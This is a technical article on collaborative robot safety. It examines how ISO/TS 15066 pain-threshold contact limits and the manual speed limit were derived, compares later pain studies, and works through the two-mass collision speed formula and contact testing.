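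Some robots may not take longer to stop as they age. OMRON's *iX4 650 H/HS and 800 H/HS Robot with EtherCAT User's Manual*, for a fast pick-and-place robot, states that neither ageing nor normal use lengthens the robot's stops, and that only a failed component would. An annual measurement would still be a cheap way to find such a failure.

### The 250 mm/s limit for manual programming

Programmers often have to work inside the fence, close to a moving arm. The programmer, instead of a sensor, must then notice a dangerous movement and trigger the stop, so human reaction time becomes part of the response time. KUKA requires users to test every new or modified program first in a slow manual mode that limits the arm to 250 mm/s.

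The figure goes back at least to the American robot standard of 1986, which set a maximum slow speed of 10 inches (about 250 mm) per second. ISO endorsed the same speed. In *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, Helander and Karwan (1987) call it "clearly arbitrary" and report that members of the American committee recognised this. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, proposed a slower maximum of 6 inches (about 150 mm) per second, and Japanese guidance recommended 140 mm/s.

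Only the Japanese figure seems to have come from an experiment on people. In 1984, Sugimoto and colleagues had 11 participants press a button that should have made a robot rise, but the robot moved toward them instead. Participants took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop it. The researchers added two standard deviations to get 1.42 seconds, in which a robot at 140 mm/s travels about 20 cm. They expected a programmer's face to be 20 to 30 cm away, so the robot would stop just in time. At the international limit of 250 mm/s, it would travel 36 cm, which is too far even before adding the robot's own stopping time.

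Helander, Karwan and Etherton found faster reactions in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987). Nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button when it went past its usual end point. Their average reaction time was about 0.40 seconds at 150 mm/s, 0.31 at 250 mm/s and 0.25 at 450 mm/s. Faster movements were easier to notice, so the overrun less than doubled, from 6 cm to 10.9 cm, when the speed tripled. But the men had practised and knew that overruns would happen, so a programmer concentrating on a weld would probably react more slowly.

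People may also stand closer to a slow robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students chose the closest distance they thought safe as an arm approached. The median was 1.3 cm when the arm moved at 140 mm/s and 19.5 cm at 460 mm/s. The arm would cross those distances in about 0.09 and 0.42 seconds, both less than the average reaction time in Sugimoto's experiment. Helander and Karwan caution that students in a laboratory may not behave like robot operators. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that low speed alone is enough to protect people.

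The 250 mm/s limit is therefore a convention that gives most people some time to react, but the evidence from the 1980s does not show that it gives everyone enough time.

### Why stopping tests work for a bolted arm

The stopping time of a bolted arm depends on a few factors that an integrator can control or measure. The mounting stays the same, the task sets the load and path, and the controller can cap the speed. Increasing the speed, load or extension usually lengthens the stopping time, so a test with all three at their maximum covers most milder cases.

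In ABB's published tests, only one joint moves at a time, and the company warns that a stop can take longer when several joints are moving. But the integrator can run the actual program with the actual load, trigger stops where the arm is fastest or most extended, and repeat the test after any change.

Cutting the power also usually leaves the arm in a safe state, because the brakes hold the joints. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires the arm to keep a safe position if the power fails. However, KUKA warns that an overloaded arm or one with a defective brake can sag, and forbids anyone to stand underneath. ABB's *Stopping distance / time* (2020) notes that some joints of a small cobot may move slightly after a stop because of gravity and inertia. But the base stays bolted down, so even a sagging arm can only hit someone within its reach.

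## Pain thresholds by body region

ISO's first contact limits for robots were the same for every part of the body, including the palm and the temple. The 2006 robot standard let a robot work beside people if it exerted no more than 150 newtons of static force or 80 watts of dynamic power. Today's limits cover 29 points on the body, and ISO intends them to mark the onset of pain.

### From injury to pain

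BGIA, then the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published separate limits for each region of the body as recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots (BGIA, 2009) and revised them in 2011. According to *Research on the effectiveness of prevention measures at the workplace*, proceedings from the International Social Security Association, BGIA compiled injury data from publications and databases and checked some of the resulting limits in the laboratory. According to DGUV, a team of experts, including robot manufacturers and users, agreed on the content of the recommendations.

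Those limits did not rule out pain. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) quotes the insurers' criterion, which excluded bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton but presumably allowed bruises.

In 2016, ISO adopted a stricter criterion in ISO/TS 15066, under which unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*). Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for using pain as the limit. First, nobody had accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and it would be hard to justify injuring volunteers to get them. Second, pain begins at lower loads than mild injury, so a robot that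 stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

In 2010, the Mainz researchers reviewed the literature and found no systematic, standardised measurements of pressure pain across the body, so DGUV funded a new study, project FP 317.

### How the Mainz team measured pain

Muttray's study tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. The researchers worked with the insurers and the robot experts on a DIN committee to choose the 29 points for their relevance to safety at work. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, women's breasts because they are especially sensitive, and the feet because industrial workers wear safety shoes. People at home usually don't, yet there is no measured limit for a household robot stepping on someone's foot.

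DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the point where a growing feeling of pressure first becomes pain. The team measured it with an algometer, a machine that presses on the body and records the force. Supports held the volunteer still while the machine pushed a square probe, 14 mm wide with rounded edges, against the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most points and by 2 at the jaw, temple and neck. The volunteer pressed a button as soon as the pressure became painful, and the probe drew back.

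After ten practice readings, the team took three readings at each point, usually over two days. These made up about 8,600 of the study's 12,047 readings. Most of the others came from 40 volunteers who repeated the procedure a week or two later so the team could check how consistent the results were.

Pressure was harder to measure than force. A film on the probe held 184 sensors, but it could not cover the corners, where the pressure tends to be highest. The researchers estimated the corner pressures by linear extrapolation from neighbouring sensors, then scaled all the pressures so that the total force matched the force on the algometer. The highest pressure in a reading could therefore be a calculated value.

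Thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle in the jaw, the median was 15 N, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 9 and 26 N. At the pad of the forefinger on the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 N, and the same percentiles were 35 and 102 N. Men had higher thresholds than women, metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers, and age made little difference.

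### The choice of the 75th percentile

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* leaves it to ISO's committee to turn the Mainz team's results into limits. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) says only that the standards work used specific pressures from the distribution. Behrens and Pliske's *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) identifies those pressures as the third quartile, or 75th percentile.

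A 75th-percentile limit protects only about 25 per cent of people from pain, not 75 per cent. Three quarters of the volunteers had a pain threshold at or below the limit, so a robot that pressed up to the limit would hurt them.

In the Mainz measurements, half the volunteers felt pain at the jaw by 66 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), while ISO allows 110. At the forefinger pad, the median pain threshold was 185 N/cm² and the ISO limit is 270. If ISO had used the 10th percentile, to spare nine people in ten from pain, the limits would be 34 N/cm² at the jaw and 84 N/cm² at the forefinger pad, about a third of the present ones.

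*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports a Korean impact trial and defends the 75th percentile because very few mild injuries occurred. But each participant stopped at their own pain threshold, so the trial did not test what happens to a sensitive person at the group's 75th percentile. The low injury rate also does not show that the limit prevents pain.

### The limits

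Every point has both a force limit and a pressure limit, because the same force hurts more through a small surface. Behrens and Pliske explain this by the way nerves transmit pain. A few strong signals from a small area or many weak ones from a large area can both be enough to cause pain. In their model, the two limits combine like this:

allowed force = pressure limit × contact area, up to the force limit

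For example, ISO limits contact with the abdomen to a pressure of 140 N/cm² and a force of 110 N. If the pressure were even, the pressure limit would be stricter for any contact area below 0.8 cm², a square about 9 mm wide. Real pressure is higher near edges, so the pressure limit can also be stricter for larger areas, and an integrator has to check both limits.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) reproduces ISO's limits for slow pressing (quasi-static contact). The table lists some of them, along with the limits for impact (transient contact), which are twice as high.

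| Region and point | Slow force (N) | Slow pressure (N/cm²) | Impact force (N) | Impact pressure (N/cm²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 | 110 | None given | None given |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 120 | 280 | 240 |
| Abdomen (muscle) | 110 | 140 | 220 | 280 |
| Upper arm (deltoid muscle) | 150 | 190 | 300 | 380 |
| Hand (forefinger pad, non-dominant) | 140 | 270 | 280 | 540 |
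| Thigh (muscle) | 220 | 250 | 440 | 500 |
| Lower leg (shin) | 130 | 220 | 260 | 440 |

ISO/TS 15066 treats the skull, forehead and face as critical zones and gives no impact limits for them. Integrators must prevent contact with these areas wherever reasonably practicable, so the 65 N limit for the face does not generally permit a robot to press on it.

### Which limits came from experiments

Only the pressure limits for slow pressing came from the Mainz measurements. Behrens and colleagues describe the other limits, for impacts and for pressing by blunt surfaces, as preliminary estimates from the literature. So when ISO published the limits, no matching experiment supported the force limits for slow pressing or either column of impact limits.

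The Mainz team also measured the forces at which volunteers felt pain, and these were far below ISO's force limits. At the jaw, 90 per cent of the volunteers felt pain by 26 N, compared with ISO's limit of 65 N. But the team used a small, hard probe, and people can tolerate more force from a broad, soft surface. The gap shows that an integrator can't rely on the force limit alone for a small tool, but it doesn't prove that the force limits are wrong.

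The factor of two for impacts is also an approximation. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* cites Japanese experiments by Yamada and colleagues (1997) that found people typically tolerate about twice as much in an impact as in slow pressing. ISO applied the same factor to every region except the head. An impact force limit is therefore an estimate from the literature multiplied by a general ratio, so an error in either affects the limit.

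### Testing impacts in Magdeburg

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg tested impacts and slow pressing on people between 2015 and 2019. Behrens and colleagues report results from 112 people at 28 of the 29 points. The researchers left out the neck muscle because their medical advisers thought an impact there could affect nerves that control vital functions.

For slow pressing, the researchers used a hand-cranked algometer. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg into a body part held in place by straps and cushions. They increased the pendulum's speed a little each time until the volunteer said "stop". They took the midpoint between the last two impacts as the threshold, since the true value lay between them. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before the impact.

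The team measured pressure with a square probe of the same shape as the one used in Mainz. They also used a foam disc 30 mm across, which spread the force evenly and so gave the first experimental limits for blunt surfaces at most of these points.

With the foam disc, the impact limits that Behrens and Pliske derived were between 1.1 and 2.8 times their slow limits, so the results do not support a single factor of two. The ratio was below 2 at 17 of the 28 points, including the breastbone (1.2), the abdomen (1.3) and the deltoid muscle (1.3). At the forefinger pad it was 2.6. Doubling the slow limit therefore gives an impact limit that is too high for much of the trunk and lower than necessary for most of the hand. Different groups of volunteers did the slow and impact tests at most points, so some of the variation in the ratio may come from differences between the groups rather than the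 type of contact.

The impact limits differ more. ISO allows 280 N on the breastbone and 220 N on the abdomen, while Behrens and Pliske propose 110 N and 80 N. The shin limits are close, at 260 N and 270 N respectively. On the forefinger pad, ISO's limit is lower, at 280 N compared with 410 N.

A robot designed to just meet ISO's limits could strike someone's stomach with almost three times the force that Fraunhofer's data would allow at the same percentile, and it might move more slowly than it needs to around people's fingers.

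### How the slow limits compare

In Korea, Han and colleagues pressed on all 29 body points in 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29. They used a small, hard probe to measure pressure and a larger, rubber-faced one to measure force. The men reported when they first felt pain and again when they could bear no more.

The next table compares their 75th percentiles for pain onset with those from Fraunhofer and with ISO's limits. All values are for slow pressing.

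| Point | Force: ISO (N) | Force: Fraunhofer (N) | Force: Korean men (N) | Pressure: ISO (N/cm²) | Pressure: Fraunhofer (N/cm²) | Pressure: Korean men (N/cm²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 50 | 36 | 110 | 30 | 23 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 50 | 120 | 70 | 39 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 37 | 140 | 40 | 39 |
| Deltoid muscle | 150 | 100 | 59 | 190 | 90 | 61 |
| Forefinger pad, non-dominant | 140 | 160 | 157 | 270 | 80 | 135 |
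| Thigh | 220 | 160 | 87 | 250 | 80 | 71 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 94 | 220 | 210 | 87 |

ISO's force limits, which came from the literature, are higher than both sets of measurements on the face, trunk, upper arm and thigh, but lower than both at the forefinger. The limits are therefore too high in many places, and they also vary incorrectly from one body region to another.

The pressure results are more surprising, because ISO's pressure limits did come from an experiment. Fraunhofer's values are less than half of ISO's at most of these points, even though both teams used the same probe shape and a similar procedure. Behrens and Pliske noticed that the two studies differed much less in force than in pressure. If the Magdeburg volunteers' greater sensitivity explained the gap, both values should have been lower by a similar amount. The most likely explanation is a difference in how the two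 teams measured or calculated pressure.

Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz pressures represent people's pain thresholds, and recommend replacing them. But their own evidence is limited. Their pressures come from a control group of only 11 people, although each gave several readings. The film on Fraunhofer's probe had the same gaps at the corners, which the team also had to fill with estimates. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check these estimates but did not have the budget to finish it.

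An earlier Korean study also supports lower limits. Park and colleagues tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points on the body, using a probe of the same size. The 75th percentile of the men's pain thresholds was below ISO's limit at every point except the back of the hand. On the thigh, it was 94 N/cm², while ISO allows 250.

Park's volunteers also stopped at a higher level of pain, 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, which the researchers described as about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The Mainz volunteers stopped when pain was just noticeable, so Park's thresholds should have been higher. Most were lower, which makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to the Magdeburg control group.

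The definition of pain could also explain why the two Korean studies differ. Han and colleagues asked volunteers to report the onset of mild pain and found a 75th percentile of 39 N/cm² on the abdomen, compared with 91 N/cm² in the earlier study. A pain threshold depends on what researchers tell volunteers to report, so better sensors cannot remove this uncertainty.

The second measurement by Han and colleagues helps check how painful ISO's limits are. On the thigh, three quarters of the men reached the most pressure they could bear at or below 267 N/cm², only slightly above ISO's limit of 250 N/cm². At the jaw, the figures are 118 and 110 N/cm². If pressures from the Korean equipment are comparable with those from Mainz, some of ISO's limits are closer to the most that young men can stand than to the onset of pain.

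### Impacts on people who can move

Fraunhofer strapped its volunteers in place, which makes impacts easier to repeat but less like most collisions. The Korean trial in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* left the body free to move. A pendulum of about 13 kg struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh at 0.8 to 2 m/s. The pendulum carried either a metal cylinder with a 40 mm radius or a wedge with a rounded edge.

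The resulting limits were higher than Fraunhofer's but below ISO's. The wedge generally caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder, so one force limit per body part may not be enough for robots with differently shaped surfaces. Participants also tolerated more force on the upper arm than on the thigh, whereas ISO's limit is almost 50% higher for the thigh than for the upper arm.

The researchers also tried to measure pressure, but their film could not cover the whole contact surface and was probably too slow to capture the peak. Fraunhofer's results are therefore the main experimental check on ISO's impact pressure limits.

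### Why the 2025 edition has the old numbers

ISO kept its 2016 contact limits in the 2025 edition and adopted none of the newer values, including those Behrens and Pliske had recommended in 2019 for future standards.

Replacing the limits would also mean changing the test equipment. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) explains that the springs in the measuring instruments must match the stiffness of the human body. ISO took those stiffness values from the same literature survey as the preliminary limits, and nobody had verified them on people. Using new limits with the old springs would give wrong results and could put workers at risk. This may be one reason for the delay, and the planned successor to ISO/TS 15066 could replace both together.

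### Is pain a safe substitute for injury?

Volunteers in these studies were rarely injured. In Mainz, 16 of the 12,047 readings left a small bruise (haematoma) on the pelvis, thigh or calf. These affected 10 people, or roughly one volunteer in ten. The bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements onward, so repeated pressing on the same spot may have contributed. The team also recorded 211 skin changes of all kinds, mostly redness that faded within minutes. Behrens and colleagues report no injuries from the Fraunhofer tests.

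This is good evidence that people can stop at their own pain threshold without injury, but weaker evidence about ISO's limits, because a sensitive person would have stopped the test well before reaching them. On the jaw, for example, someone at the 10th percentile stopped at 34 N/cm², less than a third of ISO's limit.

The Korean men who continued until they could bear no more pain are a better test. Han and colleagues found minor bruising in very few of them, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. But most still felt some pain when a specialist pressed on the base of the neck and the breastbone a day or two later. The men were healthy and in their twenties, so the result may not hold for an older workforce.

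The margin between pain and injury is less certain. DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*, which describes the preparatory work for the Mainz study, says pain thresholds generally lie close to the onset of injury. Behrens and colleagues cite later experiments in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that caused pain. The later figure is more convincing for blunt impacts because it comes from tests in which researchers checked people for those injuries.

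ISO's impact force limit is 2.75 times Fraunhofer's for the abdomen and about 2.5 times Fraunhofer's for the breastbone. If Fraunhofer's values are right, these ISO limits are well above the onset of pain. A factor of three above the onset would be a comfortable margin, but a robot could use up most of it without exceeding these limits.

Some researchers nevertheless consider the present approach too cautious. Han and colleagues argue that limits based on maximum bearable pain would let robots work faster with little extra risk. Behrens and colleagues expect that true pain-onset limits would make cobots slow, and want to discuss using the onset of injury instead. There is a reasonable case for that, since a factory might accept an occasional painful knock but not a bruise. However, it would be a mistake to raise the existing limits on the grounds that they only prevent pain, because many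 of them are already above the onset of pain.

Pain is also a poor warning in some parts of the body. Fraunhofer's medical advisers feared that a blow to the neck muscle could make a volunteer briefly lose consciousness and fall. ISO's limits still allow an impact of 300 N there. Behrens and Pliske suggest 80 N, but they estimated it from the chewing muscle, whose thresholds in the Mainz data were similar to the neck muscle's. Neither figure comes from impact tests on people's necks.

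In the laboratory, the algometer drew back as soon as the volunteer pressed the button, whereas a robot that has clamped someone's hand in a workplace may hold it until another person frees it. A force that is barely painful for a moment could become much more painful over several minutes, and none of these studies tested that.

### What a single limit hides

Pain thresholds vary widely mostly because of lasting differences between people. Muttray and colleagues found this in their statistical analysis, and Park and colleagues also saw much larger differences between participants than between repeated measurements. So a robot contact that hurts one worker but not another will probably hurt the same worker every time.

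Those differences can be large. When Fraunhofer pressed the foam disc slowly on the abdomen, the lowest reading was about 5 N, the median was 36 N and the highest was 157 N. Even 60 N, the limit Behrens and Pliske propose, would therefore be painful for most people. They correct the measurements but keep ISO's choice of the 75th percentile.

Women tend to have lower pain thresholds than men, so contact at a limit that causes pain in three quarters of a mixed group would probably cause pain in more than three quarters of the women. Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that adjusts the limits to the share of men in the workforce, which they assumed to be 70 per cent. A workplace with mostly women would need lower limits to give the same protection.

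The evidence on other groups is less consistent. Metalworkers had higher thresholds in the Mainz study, but Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and other people. Age had little effect in the Mainz study, while men under 30 in Park's study had thresholds 3 to 33 per cent lower than those of older men. Differences in sampling could explain these inconsistencies. Volunteers for a pain experiment may also be unusual, and 77 of the 100 people in the Mainz study scored below average for neuroticism, a personality trait linked to anxiety.

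The 29 points also do not represent the whole body. Behrens and colleagues warn that pain thresholds can vary substantially within a small area, so a limit may be valid only for the exact point where researchers measured it. A robot's elbow could easily hit a more sensitive spot a few centimetres away.

The Mainz team also excluded people with clotting disorders, weakened bones, skin diseases or chronic pain, and anyone taking painkillers or aspirin. These precautions were sensible, but many people with these conditions have jobs. Someone with weakened bones may feel pain at the same force as a healthy person but suffer a fracture at a lower force than a healthy person would. Muttray and colleagues conclude that their thresholds are safe for healthy people and do not readily apply to people who are ill.

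## From a pain threshold to a speed limit

The formula in ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit using the stiffness of the body part, the mass of the person and the mass of the robot. Engineers can reasonably disagree about all three values, and for a trapped hand their choices can change the permitted speed tenfold.

### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the robot as a single mass, m_R, moving in a straight line at speed v. The body part it hits is a second mass, m_H, which starts at rest and is free to move. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue. If the person is moving too, v is the speed of the robot relative to the person.

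After contact the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring is at its shortest when both are moving at the same speed, v*. If no other forces act, their total momentum has not changed:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

Together they now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The spring holds the difference, E:

E = ½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H) v*²

Replacing v* with its value from the first equation gives:

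E = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses.

A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, so the collision just reaches the limit F_max when ½μv² = F_max²/2k. Solving for the speed gives:

v_max = F_max / √(kμ) = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Zanella and colleagues reach the same formula, but the last version in their paper has a misprint. The square root should also cover twice the maximum energy.

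Doubling the force limit doubles the permitted speed, while a body part four times as stiff halves it. A lighter robot may move faster, but if the robot is much heavier than the body part, μ is close to m_H and making the robot a little lighter barely raises the permitted speed.

ISO/TS 15066 derives the formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Critics object that real collisions usually involve some bounce. Zanella and colleagues point out that the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any bounce, so the bounce can't affect whether the robot exceeded the limit.

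### Effective mass of the person

The mass m_H is the effective mass of a body part at the point and in the direction of contact. It can differ from the part's own mass because joints connect the part to the rest of the body. A typical man's forearm has a mass of about 1.4 kg, but ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it.

The difference is much larger for the thigh, which has a mass of about 9.8 kg but counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body. ISO's reason, which Zanella and colleagues quote, is that the legs are "not free to recoil or retract from impact while the operator is standing". The higher figure is more cautious because it lowers the permitted speed, by about 31 per cent for a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg.

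### Effective mass of the robot

For the robot, ISO offers a shortcut:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the payload. A kilogram of payload counts twice as much as a kilogram of arm, because the payload is at the end of the arm and moves at full speed, while the parts near the base hardly move.

Even this simple rule can give different effective masses for the same robot. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, estimated that an unloaded UR10e has 30 kg of moving parts, which makes its effective mass 15 kg. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a study of how people interpret the specification, calculated an effective mass of 10.87 kg from the manufacturer's figures for the joints. For a body part that cannot move, the lower mass allows a 17 per cent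 higher speed.

A more exact method uses the robot's posture and the direction of the collision:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. M in this formula is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard each joint is to accelerate. Both matrices change as the arm moves, so the effective mass changes too.

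The shortcut can overestimate or underestimate effective mass. For example, it gives a single uniform 12 kg link, turning about one end, an effective mass of 6 kg everywhere. For a sideways collision, the true value is 4 kg at the tip and 16 kg halfway along. The midpoint moves at half the speed of the tip, which makes up for its greater effective mass, but a speed limit based on 6 kg would still be too low at the tip and too high at the midpoint.

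The link's effective mass is infinite for a push along its length, because the link can't move in that direction. A robot arm comes close to this when it is almost straight. According to Kirschner and colleagues, the specification says to avoid contact in such postures.

In practice, the shortcut is more often too cautious. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a Franka Emika Panda, a small seven-jointed cobot, across its workspace and in 20 directions at each position. On average, the shortcut permitted only 57 per cent of the speed allowed by the calculated mass for the chest, back and abdomen, and 90 per cent for the hand, which is so light that the robot's mass matters less. The more exact method could let a robot work much faster, but its controller would need an accurate model of the arm and its payload, as well as the direction of a possible collision.

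### A worked chest impact

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg hits someone on the breastbone. ISO's force limit for this impact is 280 N, and the chest's stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The example uses ISO's effective mass for the back, 40 kg, as the person's mass. Zanella and colleagues' results for the back and chest change by the same percentages, which implies the two regions have the same effective mass.

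The spring can store 280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.57 joules at the limit. The reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55 = 10.9 kg, so the highest permitted speed is:

v_max = 280 / √(25,000 × 10.9) = 0.54 m/s

At that speed the robot has 2.16 joules of kinetic energy. The tissue absorbs 1.57 joules, and the rest remains as kinetic energy in the robot and the person, now moving together at about 0.15 m/s. In the model, compression peaks at 11 mm, about 33 milliseconds after contact. The robot has very little time to react, so the limit applies to its speed before contact.

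If the person's back is against a wall, the chest can't recoil. The model represents this with an infinite m_H, so μ equals the robot's 15 kg. The permitted speed falls to 0.46 m/s under the 280 N limit for impacts, or 0.23 m/s under the 140 N limit for slow pressing.

A small contact area can have as large an effect. ISO limits the pressure of an impact on the breastbone to 240 N/cm², so a tool that touches only 0.5 cm² of it may exert no more than 120 N.

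| Contact with the chest | Force limit (N) | Energy in the tissue (J) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free to recoil, broad surface | 280 | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Clamped, broad surface, impact limit | 280 | 1.57 | 0.46 |
| Clamped, broad surface, slow limit | 140 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Free to recoil, 0.5 cm² | 120 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Clamped, 0.5 cm², slow limit | 60 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The same robot may therefore move at 0.54 m/s or at less than a fifth of that speed, depending on its tool and what is behind the person.

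### Contact area and pressure

Zanella and colleagues point out that the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area, so 2 cm² allows twice the speed of 1 cm², but this holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. On the breastbone, the force limit of 280 N becomes stricter at about 1.2 cm², and a larger area does not raise the permitted speed any further. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide to power and force limiting, explains that force still matters for broad or padded surfaces because a soft impact could overload deeper tissue or knock someone over even if the pressure on the skin is low.

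The example also assumes that the pressure is even, although it could exceed the limit at the tool's edges. It treats the chest as equally stiff whatever touches it, but a small object probably meets less resistance than a broad one. Behrens and Zimmermann describe tests in which people tolerated about the same depth of indentation from three sizes of probe, although the force differed significantly. If tissue is softer under a small probe, it absorbs more energy before reaching the same force, so the formula's speed limit is too cautious.

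Two pendulum impacts from Fraunhofer's tests on the arm and hand show how poorly force alone can predict pain. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports that the pendulum weighed about 16.5 kg both times and swung at 1.0 and 1.1 m/s. The first impact produced 928 N but a peak pressure of only 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. The second produced less than a third of the force, 292 N, but a peak pressure of 366 N/cm², and the pain rating was 4. These are only two impacts, so differences between volunteers or body parts may have contributed.

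An energy limit alone has the same weakness. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle and a foam ball that deliver equal energy, where only the needle causes sharp pain. In Fraunhofer's separate pilot study of injury, only power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, seemed not to depend on the object's shape. The study had only 21 participants, so this finding is more a lead for future research than a basis for new limits.

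### Testing an installed robot

Because a calculation can be wrong in many ways, integrators measure the contact directly. They use a spring-mounted plate covered with a soft layer. A load cell behind the spring records force, and a thin film on top of the soft layer records pressure.

DGUV's guide and COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, describe similar procedures:

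1. Take the possible contacts from the risk assessment, including the body part, the part of the robot that would hit it and the robot's posture at that moment.
2. Fit the spring and soft layer for the body part. For the chest, DGUV specifies a 25 N/mm spring.
3. Switch off any function that reduces the force but is not a safety function, since it might not work in a real accident.
4. Run the real program with the real tool and workpiece, and let the robot hit the instrument.
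5. Record the force at least 1,000 times a second and, under DGUV's guide, filter out frequencies above 100 Hz.
6. Compare the peak in the first half-second with the impact limits, and any force or pressure that continues after that with the limits for slow pressing.

The robot fails if either force or pressure is too high. The integrator then usually lowers the speed or the robot's force setting. If the pressure is still too high, the tool needs a larger surface or padding.

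COVR requires a separate test for every combination of tool, workpiece and safety setting that applies to a hazardous contact. For example, a robot holding a screw needs a separate test from the same robot with an empty gripper, because the screw may be what hits the person.

A free impact is harder to reproduce than a clamped one, because a person's arm would move away but an instrument bolted to a frame doesn't. ISO/PAS 5672, a specification that ISO published in 2023 for these measurements, lets the tester either use an instrument whose measuring unit moves or fix the instrument in place and convert the result. The two-mass model gives a rough estimate of the correction. A fixed instrument behaves like a body part of infinite mass, so it should read √(1 + m_R/m_H) times the force on a free body part. For a 15 kg robot, that is 1.2 times the force on the chest but 5.1 times the force on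 a hand, using ISO's hand mass of 0.6 kg.

The specification also covers the instrument's design, calibration and sensor requirements, as well as the analysis and the test report. Its worked examples are a pick-and-place robot and a mobile picking robot. It is meant to help people apply standards such as Annex N of ISO 10218-2, so it contains methods rather than new pain limits.

ISO wrote it for professional use in industry and services. It does not apply to consumer robots, although ISO allows people to use the methods there if they consider them appropriate. It does not cover friction, shearing or falling, and it gives no method for identifying hazardous contacts. A robot could therefore pass every test and still hurt someone through a contact that the risk assessment missed.

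### How accurate the measurements are

*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that a certified instrument recorded an average of 98 N in clamped contacts, with a spread of 44 N either way. The researchers attribute the spread to small differences in where the robot hit the instrument and when it received the command to stop. They conclude that the robot was safe because the average was below the 140 N limit. That conclusion is too generous, because if 44 N is the standard deviation, a collision only one standard deviation above the average would reach 142 N. The researchers had also put extra foam on the instrument, and they estimate that the force would be about 20 per cent higher without it.

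The instrument is also softer than its spring's rated stiffness. Behrens and Zimmermann found that a 75 N/mm spring, which DGUV specifies for the hand, and the standard soft layer on top of it have a combined stiffness of only 47.5 N/mm. In the two-mass model, this would reduce the measured force by about 20 per cent. IFA, DGUV's research institute, has published a table for converting readings when the instrument's stiffness differs from the body's.

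DGUV reports that, in practice, changing the spring made only a slight difference to the measured force, so it allows testers to use the 75 N/mm spring for every body part if the robot can't reach the head or neck. According to the model, replacing a 25 N/mm spring with a 75 N/mm one should raise the force by 73 per cent at the same speed. The measured difference was smaller, possibly because most of these tests involved clamped hands and forearms, where the force may depend more on when the robot stops pushing than on its momentum.

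### Is tissue a linear spring?

In the model, each extra millimetre of compression adds the same force. Behrens and Zimmermann checked this against data from Fraunhofer's impact tests on volunteers. At most points on the body, the tissue was soft at first and then stiffened, after which force rose roughly in a straight line. The next table compares their results with the springs DGUV specifies.

| Body part | Specified spring (N/mm) | Measured at first (N/mm) | Measured in the linear part (N/mm) |
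| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breastbone | 25 | 10.9 | 25.6 |
| Chest muscle | 25 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Pelvic bone | 25 | 18.5 | 78.2 |
| Forefinger pad | 75 | 23.4 | 66.5 |
| Shin | 60 | 38.7 | 143.5 |

The soft start matters little because, at the force limits from the Fraunhofer tests, it accounts for less than a fifth of the absorbed energy at every point in the table. On the breastbone, the 25 N/mm spring stores almost exactly as much energy as the measured tissue.

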